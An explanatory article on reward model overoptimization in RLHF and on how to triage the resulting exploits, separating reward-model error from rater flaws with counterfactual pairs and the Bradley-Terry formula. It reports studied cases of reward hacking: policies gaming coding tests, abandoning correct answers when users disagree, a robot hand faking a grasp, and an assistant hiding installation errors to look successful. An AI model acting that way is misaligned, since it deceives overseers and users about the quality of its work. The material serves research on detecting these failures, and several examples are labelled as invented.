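# Triage of exploits found by overoptimizing against a reward model

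## What does training hard against a reward model turn up?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People are too slow and too expensive to judge every answer in a training run, so developers collect a limited number of judgements and train a second model, the reward model, on them to score the answers. The reward model only approximates people's judgements, and a language model trained against it for long enough tends to produce bad answers that score high. The recurring features of these answers are called exploits. Triage means sorting the exploits, which can be numerous and differ greatly in importance. They also differ in origin, since some come from faults in the reward model and others from faults in the judgements it was trained on.

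### From choices to scores

Raters are the people, or models used in their place, who judge which of two answers is better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an OpenAI project in which raters read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons. Careful people disagree on this task. On a sample of pairs, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with their raters 77% of the time. The pairs and the raters' choices make up the preference data.

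To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score s, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. The reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that outputs a single number, and it is trained to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

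Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Adding five points to every answer's score doesn't change the model's predictions about which answers raters prefer, so a raw score of 7 is uninformative by itself. The model is fitted only to the answers in the preference data, but it will score any text, including text unlike anything a rater saw.

### Training a policy on the score

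The language model in training is the policy, and the policy as it stood before this training is the reference policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the reference policy. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

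s(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives this answer and π_ref(y|x) the probability that the reference policy does. An answer that has become ten times as likely costs 2.3β points. The average of the log term over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, so the run as a whole maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer. It also keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model trained.

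How strongly a run optimizes against the reward model depends largely on β and the number of training steps. In theory, the best policy for this objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by e^(s/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. A one-point lead in score therefore multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Real runs stop short of this optimum, but the arithmetic shows how a small, consistent error in the score can come to dominate what a policy writes.

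### Overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model at different values of β, and asked raters to compare the policies' summaries with ones people had written. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, the raters' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher scores went with summaries they liked less. Samples from a heavily trained policy still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but in peculiar wording. A person had summarized one post in a plain sentence about wanting to learn gymnastics, while the policy wrote a rant beginning "28yo dude stubbornly postponees". The same misspelling appeared in the summary of a post about a work computer.

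This is overoptimization, which means training past the point where a higher reward model score still means better answers. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, but the researcher Nathan Lambert distinguishes the two in a lecture (*Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*). An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy gets higher reward model scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer reflect what people want. Testing on held-out prompts therefore doesn't reveal overoptimization if the same reward model scores the answers.

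The classic measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements to fit curves would have cost too much, so the team replaced human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then optimized against the proxies while tracking both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

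The curves were regular enough to write down. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where a governs the early climb and b how soon the gains give out. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller b and so peaked later. More preference data helped as well, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one of 1.2 billion. The KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues left out of most runs, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warned that this could depend on their settings.

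The design has a serious gap for triage. The gold model's verdict is correct by definition, so the experiment has none of the errors human raters make when they are tired, skim or trust a confident tone. Every exploit in it is a failure of the small reward model to copy the gold model. Gao and colleagues state that their set-up excludes a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. One of their examples of this mismatch is a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

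Later work has largely kept the gold model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Under that law, ten times as much preference data supports only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. That is reassuring about careless raters but is little evidence about biased ones, because random errors average out over many comparisons, while a bias that most raters share does not. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work.

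### Where reward models still do the scoring

Much of the field has moved to rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) notes that such rewards sustain much longer training. But no program can check a counselling reply, and *StoryAlign* (2026) makes the same point about fiction, which has no standard solution. One substitute is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. Baldo and colleagues object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, whereas preference data can capture qualities that are hard to put into words.

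Current training recipes still use reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes a stage of reinforcement learning against an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, with a length penalty. Its developers kept instruction-following and agentic prompts out of that stage because the reward model could not reliably judge whether an answer met complex constraints. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes reward models that compare pairs of answers for creative writing.

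The older pattern, in which reward keeps rising while quality peaks and then falls, also still appears. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy against two reward models trained on human preferences, one on clinical psychologists' annotations and the other on readers' choices between stories. Both reward scores rose throughout training, while verbal habits such as opening with "Okay" spread through the answers. On outside benchmarks, the counselling policy fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 by the end of training, and the writing policy fell from 58.9 to 54.8. Language models grade these benchmarks, so the results are also approximate, but the counselling decline appeared under three different judges.

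### Overoptimizing on purpose

A developer who wants a good policy stops training before the peak, but training past it can show what is wrong with the reward model. To do this, the developer freezes the reward model so that the target doesn't change, lowers β or drops the penalty, keeps training, and reads the outputs. Checking the reward model's accuracy on a test set can't replace this, since *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that accuracy on familiar data does not by itself predict how well a reward model trains a policy.

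A milder run tends to show the same weaknesses, but less strongly. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for one 8-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, after a run with a KL penalty, and after a run without it.

| Measure | Before | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
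| Gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees | 34.1% | 53.8% | 67.6% |
| Average length of an answer, in tokens | 142 | 261 | 341 |
| Games the tests on coding tasks | 3.8% | 43.7% | 56.9% |

In the experiment on disagreement, the model's helpfulness score rose across the same three conditions, from 44.8 to 70.1 to 79.2. An exploit can spread while a general measure of quality improves, which is a reason to read the answers as well as the score curves.

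Plain overoptimization does miss things. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, hoping for bad answers with high scores. In their synthetic tests they mostly got good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Against three strong public reward models, human judges rejected the answer that the reward model preferred in only 18% to 24% of cases. A policy that the team trained specifically to score high on one reward model and low on another succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases. It produced answers that merely repeated the prompt, answers with gibberish in the middle, and answers without punctuation. Those failures are more dramatic, but an ordinary training run may never come near them. Overoptimization at least follows the path that ordinary training takes,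 only further. (Other searches train no policy at all: Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, optimize the prompt instead of the weights, which leaves the exploit spelled out in readable language.)

### What a catalogue entry should hold

In a catalogue, an exploit is a describable feature of answers that raises the reward model's score without making them better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives a real example, a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The entry below, including its numbers, is invented but follows that pattern.

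| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Apologizes in the first sentence although the user has not complained and nothing has gone wrong |
| Sample answers | "I'm sorry for any confusion. Basil needs about six hours of sun." / "Apologies for the trouble. The train takes two hours." |
| Reward bonus | +0.9 points, averaged over 200 counterfactual pairs |
| Base rate | 2% of the reference policy's answers |
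| Prevalence | 64% of the trained policy's answers at step 600 |
| First appeared | Passed 10% of answers at step 180, at a KL divergence of 9 |

The description has to be exact enough for a second reader to use it to sort new answers, and "too apologetic" would be too vague. The samples should come with their prompts and scores so that the reader can check the description against actual answers.

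The reward bonus is the average rise in score from adding the feature to an answer. Measuring it takes counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the suspected feature. Without these pairs, apologetic answers might score higher only because they are longer. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the bonus into a predicted preference rate, which researchers can check by asking raters to compare the two versions. If the apologizing version leads by 0.9 points, raters should prefer it 71% of the time.

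Prevalence means little without the base rate, since 64% would be unremarkable if the reference policy had already apologized in 60% of its answers. The last field needs both the step, which locates the exploit within its own run, and the KL divergence, which allows a rough comparison between runs of the same kind. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than drawing many answers and keeping the best one, so this comparison does not work across methods.

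Such an entry doesn't show why the apology earns a high reward, so a developer triaging an exploit first has to decide where the fault lies. The reward model may have learned the raters' preferences wrongly, or the raters may themselves favour an apology that does nobody any good. The developer then judges how urgent the exploit is from how often it appears, how much harm it does and how easily a run with realistic settings would come to use it. Finally, the developer decides whether to relabel the preference data, retrain the reward model, add a penalty or leave the exploit alone. The first decision limits the last, because more labels from the same raters, working in the same conditions, will not remove a preference that those raters really have.

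## What does it mean for the fault to lie with the reward model, or with its raters?

A reward model that wrongly predicts its raters' judgments and one that accurately reproduces their mistakes look the same during training, because the policy receives only the score. To tell them apart, a developer has to compare the score with two other quantities.

### Three quantities and two gaps

For any answer, let r be the reward model's score, H the answer's standing with the raters who supplied the preference data, and V its standing by considered judgement, meaning the verdict of raters who have the time, facts, tools or expertise the task needs. All three use the units of the Bradley-Terry formula. To find the difference in H between two answers, a developer asks many of the original raters to compare them and computes log(p / (1 − p)), the inverse of the Bradley-Terry formula, where p is the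 share who prefer the first answer. The developer finds the difference in V the same way, using the better-equipped raters.

The gap between the score and considered judgement then splits in two:

r − V = (r − H) + (H − V)

The first part, r − H, is reward model error. The second, H − V, is rater flaw.

Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, and only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. The identity therefore applies to these differences. For an exploit, the natural difference is between the two halves of a counterfactual pair. For example, the needless apology earns a reward bonus of 0.9 points. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the version with the apology, which corresponds to 0.4 points, but only 45% prefer it once they have read the whole conversation and know that nothing went wrong, which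 corresponds to −0.2 points. The reward model error is then 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points and the rater flaw is 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6 points, which add up to the gap of 1.1 points between 0.9 and −0.2.

Some common adjustments change the units of reward scores, and a developer has to undo them before converting a lead into a preference rate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) rescaled its reward model's scores to a variance of one, so a one-point lead no longer means a 73% preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so a 90% preference corresponds to a lead of 2.8 points rather than the 2.2 given by the plain formula.

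H describes the raters as a group, so a single label is only weak evidence of it. This makes a reward model's accuracy hard to interpret. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, reported that reward models typically matched at most 60% to 75% of held-out labels, and called for research into the sources of the shortfall. Some of the shortfall may not be error. In the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, two careful people agreed on only about three pairs in four, so a reward model that had learned H perfectly would still miss many individual labels.

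A short proof in *BA-DPO* (2026) shows which rater biases can pass into a learned reward. It splits each rater's bias towards a feature into the group's average bias and that rater's deviation from it. The average bias depends only on the prompt and the answer, so a reward function can fully represent it. The deviations depend on who is judging, which the trained model never observes, so no reward function of the prompt and answer can represent them. Raters can share a bias because they think alike or because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the second possibility, that changes in raters' state during a labelling job systematically distort their choices.

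In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) drew much the same three-way distinction. Their "oracle" reward is what developers truly want, usually established by experts without a time limit. Their human reward is the verdict of individual people working under a time limit, and their training reward is a low-cost imitation of that verdict. In a programming experiment, they built the training reward to match how people check code, after a pilot study found that participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training reward's correlation with a person's verdicts was 0.59. The correlation between two people's verdicts was 0.63, and the correlation between a person's verdicts and actual correctness was 0.49. On those programs, then, the training reward predicted people's verdicts almost as well as another person could, and the larger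 gap was between people's verdicts and actual correctness.

### Five verdicts

Comparing the three quantities on a counterfactual pair leads to one of five verdicts. The examples below are invented.

| Verdict | Reward bonus | Raters, asked directly | Considered judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model error | High | Indifferent or against | Indifferent or against | Answers that repeat the user's question score higher, but raters find the repetition pointless |
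| Faithful copy of a rater flaw | High | In favour | Indifferent or against | Hurried raters prefer health advice with a precise percentage in it, and raters who look the figure up find that it is made up |
| No fault | High | In favour | In favour | Recipes with numbered steps score higher, and people who cook from them also prefer the numbers |
| Confounded data | High | Indifferent | Indifferent | Raters chose the more accurate answers, which happened to use bullet points, and the reward model learned to reward bullet points |
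| Mixture | High | Mildly in favour | Indifferent | Raters slightly prefer a confident tone, and the reward model rewards it three times as strongly as they do |

If neither the reward model nor the raters are at fault, the entry comes out of the catalogue, because a feature that people want on reflection does make answers better. But the reward model must also give the feature the same amount of credit as raters and considered judgement do. If they both value numbered steps at 0.3 points and the reward model gives them 2, most of the bonus is reward model error, and a policy trained against that reward model will use numbered steps where they aren't needed.

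The two parts can also cancel. Suppose raters wrongly prefer longer answers by 0.8 points, and a small reward model has learned only 0.1 points of this preference. Its scores are then close to considered judgement by luck. A better reward model trained on the same data would match the raters more closely, so its scores would be further from considered judgement.

Confounded data is the least intuitive of the five because every label in it is sound. Suppose that raters always choose the more accurate of two answers, and that in 90% of the pairs the more accurate answer is also the one with bullet points. Suppose also that the reward model detects bullet points easily but can tell which answer is more accurate only 80% of the time, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with formatting. The scores that best fit the labels then give 2.2 points for bullet points and 1.4 for apparent accuracy.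 A reward model that ignored formatting would predict the raters' choices less well. Yet raters who saw one answer with and without bullet points would split evenly, so adding bullet points raises r by 2.2 and leaves H unchanged. The whole gap is in r − H, which is why confounded data counts as reward model error. Calling it reward model error identifies where the gap is but doesn't mean the reward model is to blame, since the problem began with the choice of pairs. Asking the same raters about the same pairs again would produce the same labels.

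*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports this pattern in real preference data, where stylistic features occur unevenly in the chosen and rejected answers used for training. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and at −0.12 with those of people, so the models had come to rely on features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

### Pong, a robot hand and copied summaries

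Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play video games and control simulated robots, using human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They normally kept collecting comparisons as the program improved. In one experiment they used only comparisons gathered at the start of training. On the table-tennis game Pong, the program then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of what mattered, presumably because clips from early in training contain few winning shots.

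This error came entirely from the reward model. A program made the comparisons in that experiment by always preferring the clip with the higher game score, so no rater could have been careless or fooled. H equalled V by construction, so the whole error was r − H.

The robot hand example shows the opposite fault, which lies with the raters. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the same research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which made an empty hand look like a successful grasp. The raters approved, so a reward model that predicted their approval was working correctly. The researchers kept the learning method and added thick white lines to the scene so that the raters could judge depth.

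Ziegler and colleagues' summarizers are harder to classify. After 60,000 comparisons, they mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The raters preferred this output to human-written summaries by 96% to 4% on the Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on the news. They rated copying the first three sentences, which involves no learning, even higher.

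The team offered two explanations for the raters' preference for copied text. The first was that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy without mentioning copying. When the team checked 30 summaries from each source, the copying policies were accurate in 26 and 29 cases, while a model trained to imitate human summaries was accurate in 8 and 19. If this is right, raters would keep much of their preference for copying after reflection. But it does not explain why they preferred copied text to summaries that people had written. The team's second explanation was that raters may have mainly checked whether summaries were copied, because that check is quick.

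Ziegler and colleagues described the result as a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the raters evaluated, which is a gap between V and H. Agreement rates on a sample of the Reddit data suggest the same mismatch. When picking the best of four summaries, two raters agreed 46% of the time and two researchers 61%, but a researcher and a rater agreed only 38% of the time. The raters seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers', although the margins of error are wide and the pattern did not appear on a second task. The team called it "perilous" to evaluate such a policy with the raters who trained it. Their ratings can show that the policy satisfies H, but not whether it satisfies V.

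"Rater flaw" is a harsh name for some of these errors, because the instructions didn't mention copying and the work rewarded speed. H − V includes the effects of anything that made the collected choices differ from considered judgement, such as poor instructions or a bad camera angle.

### Why the raters' choices cannot reveal their own flaws

A developer can estimate reward model error by comparing the model's scores with raters' choices, and can collect as many of both as the budget allows. Estimating rater flaw would require comparing those choices with what the raters want, which no number of choices can reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalize this problem by representing a person as a reward function R, which stands for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour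 and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any theory of what the person wants.

Raters who usually choose the apologizing answer may like apologies and choose what they like. Or they may dislike apologies but have a bias that makes them choose what they dislike. Both explanations fit the labels, no matter how many are collected.

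Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not exclude the second theory, absurd as it sounds. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives leaves the behaviour unchanged and hardly lengthens the description. Other empty theories are just as short, such as the theory that the person wants nothing and acts by rote. They also conjecture that any theory people would find reasonable is more complex than these. Their arguments for this are informal, and one could reply that a complicated theory might still be the shortest account of complicated behaviour. But the sign reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to be a problem for triage, where the question is often simply whether people want a feature.

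Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the inference needs "normative assumptions" about what people want, or what counts as choosing well, which observation cannot supply. They don't think this makes the inference hopeless. People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. Developers make them too, sometimes without stating them. After the copying episode, Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters on a shared set of examples and kept those who were fast enough and agreed sufficiently with the researchers, which made the researchers' judgement the standard for V.

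### Raters who see only part of what happened

Rater flaw can occur even when raters are rational. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies raters whose only limitation is that they see just part of what a system did. They form a belief about the rest and choose according to how good the outcome probably was. Standard training on their choices then produces a reward model of how good outcomes look to them. The paper defines overestimation error as the amount by which this apparent value exceeds the true value, which is H − V when that difference is positive.

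In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and a rater reads the log. The assistant can run a command that discards error messages. Suppose, with invented values, that a failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, and that an untouched system is worth 0. A rater who sees no error message may think it 90% likely that the assistant never attempted the installation and 10% likely that it hid a failure. The rater then values the silent log at −0.6 on average, which is better than −5, so training rewards hiding the error. A rater suspicious enough to value the silent log below −5 would remove this incentive.

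Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation prints no message by default. A rater who doubts that silence means success will reward the assistant for printing a long log, even though the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call the first pattern deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that, when the same events always produce the same log, a policy that maximizes apparent value but not true value must show at least one of these patterns relative to a policy that maximizes true value but not apparent value.

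Lang and colleagues tested whether a developer could correct for the missing information without showing it to anyone. In small simulated versions of their examples, they gave the learning method an exact model of the rater's beliefs. It found the best policy in three of four cases where standard training had failed, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the remaining case because no number of comparisons can give separate values to two outcomes that always look the same to the rater. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the rater's choices are compatible with a reward function that strongly favours switching them off.

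Christiano and colleagues had encountered a mild form of this problem. The standard scoring for their simulated robots penalizes large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Raters can't see torques in a clip, so the team removed the penalty instead of expecting raters to teach it.

### Is a better-informed comparison enough?

These results are less of a problem for triage than they first appear, because deciding what to do about an exploit doesn't require a complete theory of what humans want. It only requires knowing whether the raters, or people like them, would still prefer a feature if they had a better view of the same two answers. The white lines in the robot scene provided such a view, and the full installation log would too. The only normative assumption is that people judge better when they know more and have time to think, which few developers or raters would dispute.

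Even where the assumption is sound, better-informed raters may miss something, so a preference that holds after one improvement in their information could change after the next. People's views also depend on how a question is put. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. A developer who gives raters the missing facts together with an argument against the exploit may be measuring the effect of the argument rather than the effect of the facts. It is safer to decide beforehand what the better-informed raters will receive, and to leave out any argument for a verdict.

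The reply does not work at all for matters of taste. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose, and that some tasks may have no single correct preference. More facts would not change either user's preference. Suppose that 60% of people put the detailed version two points ahead and 40% put it two points behind. Their pooled choices favour detail by 58% to 42%, a lead of 0.3 points. That lead multiplies the odds of a detailed answer by about 20 under the formula for the best possible policy, with β at 0.1. Nearly everyone then gets detail, including the 40% who dislike it. The harm comes from applying one score to people who want different things. Neither part of the identity shows a fault, because the reward model has copied H exactly and no rater has made a mistake.

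H also depends on who did the rating when groups of raters disagree. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put questions from American opinion surveys to seven open reward models and compared the answers they scored highly with those of 60 demographic groups, without treating any opinion as correct. Some reward models matched people more closely overall than others, but they tended to match the same groups best and worst, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. Elle did not compare each reward model with its own raters, so the pattern could come from reward model error, from models accurately reflecting unrepresentative raters, or from both.

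The better-informed comparison still works when groups disagree because one of them lacks a relevant fact. But if they disagree about what is worth having, V has no single value until someone decides whose judgement counts and how much. The catalogue entry for such a feature should report each group's preference separately and name the group the developer has chosen to serve.

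## How can one test where the fault lies?

Each verdict in the previous section depends on the reward model's score, the raters' preference, and considered judgement. A developer can measure all three on the same set of counterfactual pairs.

1. Write counterfactual pairs for the exploit, using the kinds of prompt on which the trained policy shows it.
2. Rewrite each answer twice, to cancel the side effects of rewriting.
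3. Score both versions with the frozen reward model and convert each difference into a predicted preference probability.
4. Show the pairs to raters like those who labelled the preference data, under the original instructions and working conditions.
5. Show the same pairs to judges equipped to give a considered judgement.
6. Search the preference data for pairs in which only one answer has the feature, and count how often the raters chose it.

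The scores and the two sets of judgements are enough to calculate reward model error and rater flaw. The search of the preference data helps explain how an error in the reward model arose.

### Writing pairs that differ in one thing

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates how a feature affects the score by having a language model rewrite each answer to add or remove the feature and leave everything else as it was. Comparing the average scores of answers with and without the feature is simpler, but the result also includes the effects of every other difference between the two groups.

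Language models asked to change one feature of a text often change others too. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change how a film review began, it also corrected the spelling. Suppose an answer scores s, the feature adds b points and the unrequested corrections add c. The rewrite with the feature then scores s + b + c, so comparing it with the original gives b + c instead of b. RATE therefore has the language model rewrite the new version to remove the feature. The corrections stay, so this second rewrite scores s + c, and the difference between the two rewrites is b.

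The team checked this on a case where the true effect should be about zero. They garbled the spelling in film reviews, but only in those that began with a vowel, and measured how much the opening vowel changed a public reward model's scores. One garbled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, then rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, and both rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite (the single-rewrite estimate) suggests that the vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites (the double-rewrite estimate) suggests that it has no effect. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the team added more misspellings, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

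On several leading real reward models, simple subtraction also estimated a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly a product of the subtraction method.

The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the feature, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's own. Exploits can violate both assumptions. Adding an apology lengthens an answer and removing one shortens it, so the effect of length does not cancel. One remedy is a control set in which the rewriter adds a neutral sentence as long as the apology. The second assumption fails if, say, the reward model rewards bold headings only in long answers and the rewriter also changes the length.

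Adding a feature to answers that lack it can also give a different result from removing it where it is present. The reward bonus in a catalogue entry measures the effect of adding it. Removing the feature from the trained policy's own answers is also useful, because it shows whether the exploit still raises the reward in the text where the developer found it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires both tests. It adds a suspected feature to the lower-scoring of two answers, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and accepts the feature only if the score moves in the expected direction each time. GPT-4o's explanations of why one answer had outscored another passed this check only 35% to 38% of the time across three reward models. A feature that someone picks out by reading high-scoring answers is therefore only a guess until tests on edited pairs confirm it.

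The choice of prompts matters as well. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measured a leading reward model's bonus for lists at 0.02 points on a broad mix of prompts and 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. They also had three language models do the rewriting, and the results sometimes differed. For long, wordy bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos, the measured bonus was 6.4 points with one rewriter and 0.3 and 1.0 with the others. A developer who used only the first rewriter would have listed a major exploit that may barely exist.

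### Compare probabilities with shares

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the version with the feature. A reward model that has learned this perfectly gives the feature a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the pairs are alike, the version with the feature scores higher in every pair. A developer who counts rankings will find that the reward model ranks that version higher 100% of the time while raters prefer it 60% of the time, and will wrongly report a severe bias in the model.

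A majority vote on each pair does not solve the problem. With three raters per pair, the majority favours the feature in 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65% of pairs. The perfect reward model still favours it in every pair, so it disagrees with the human majority 35% of the time.

The developer should compare the reward model's average predicted probability with the share of raters who choose the feature. To get that average, the developer converts each pair's score difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and then averages the probabilities. The order matters when the bonus varies between pairs. If the feature gains four points in half the pairs and loses two in the other half, the average bonus of one point converts to 73%, but the average probability is 55%.

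The reward model may also be overconfident about everything, for example after too many passes over its training data. The developer can check for this with ordinary held-out pairs. When the model gives an answer an 80% chance of being preferred, raters should choose it about 80% of the time. If they don't, the developer can divide all the scores by whatever constant makes the predictions fit best. General overconfidence is an error too, but raising β by the same factor cancels it during training, and it shouldn't count against one particular feature.

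In this invented example, each of 100 pairs has its own rater and its own expert, who has time to check the facts. The reward model's average predicted probability for the version with the exploit is 0.90. The last two columns convert the percentages into points, assuming the pairs are alike.

| Case | Reward model's probability | Raters choosing the exploit | Experts choosing it | Reward model error | Rater flaw |
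|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 35 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 2.8 points | 0.2 points |
| B | 0.90 | 88 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.2 points | 2.8 points |
| C | 0.90 | 65 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |

In case A, the reward model's prediction of 90% is far outside the 95% confidence interval for the raters' share, about 26% to 45%, so the reward model is wrong. The experts' interval, 22% to 40%, overlaps heavily with the raters', so there is no sign of a rater flaw. In case B, the raters' interval, 80% to 93%, includes the reward model's prediction. The reward model has reproduced its raters' judgment, and the experts' verdict shows that the raters were wrong. Case C has both faults, and correcting only one would leave about half the gap.

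The gap between the reward model and the experts is 3.0 points in every case. A policy trained on these scores would exploit the feature equally hard each time, and experts reading its answers would object equally often. Only the measurement with ordinary raters distinguishes the cases.

A hundred judgements are enough to detect gaps this wide. Distinguishing a 60% preference from indifference takes about 400, enough to narrow the interval to about five percentage points either way. Repeated votes on one pair, or by one person, add less information than the same number spread over new pairs and people.

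### Five features, 500 pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* contains the most direct published comparison of this kind. The team studied length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They used double rewriting to produce counterfactual pairs and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. They then compared the majority choice with the rankings of four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset.

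On average, the models' preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. That average is hard to interpret by itself, since a perfect reward model could reach 35% in the example above. The results for the individual features are more informative.

Reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while human majorities chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The ranking trap exaggerates raters' preferences, so it can't easily explain these gaps. If most raters dislike padding, a faithful reward model should normally rank the padded version first even less often than rater majorities choose it. These models ranked it first far more often, and the same pattern held for jargon, which points to reward model error on both length and jargon.

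The models and human majorities agreed most closely on structure. Both ranked the structured version first in about nine pairs out of ten, and they conflicted in only about 13% of pairs. So the raters like lists, at least for these questions, but rankings can't show whether the models reward lists too much. If three-person majorities choose lists in 89% of similar pairs, an individual rater does so about 79% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of 1.3 points. A reward model that gave lists a bonus of five points would produce the same rankings but push a policy much harder towards lists.

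The reward models and the human majorities chose the flattering version at similar overall rates, yet they disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. The raters' low agreement with one another may explain this. The team scored a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three people tossing coins would average 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes declared a tie. The raters averaged 74.1% on flattery and 71.9% on length. With so little agreement on individual pairs, the majority of three is mostly noise, and the overall share of votes is the better guide.

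For vagueness, where more than half the comparisons conflicted, it is unclear where the fault lies. The questions were about research on language processing, so three of the researchers judged the pairs themselves instead of recruiting raters. Their judgements are probably more considered than an ordinary rater's. The reward models favoured vague answers that these experts rejected, but ordinary raters may have favoured them too. If so, the models learned raters' preferences correctly.

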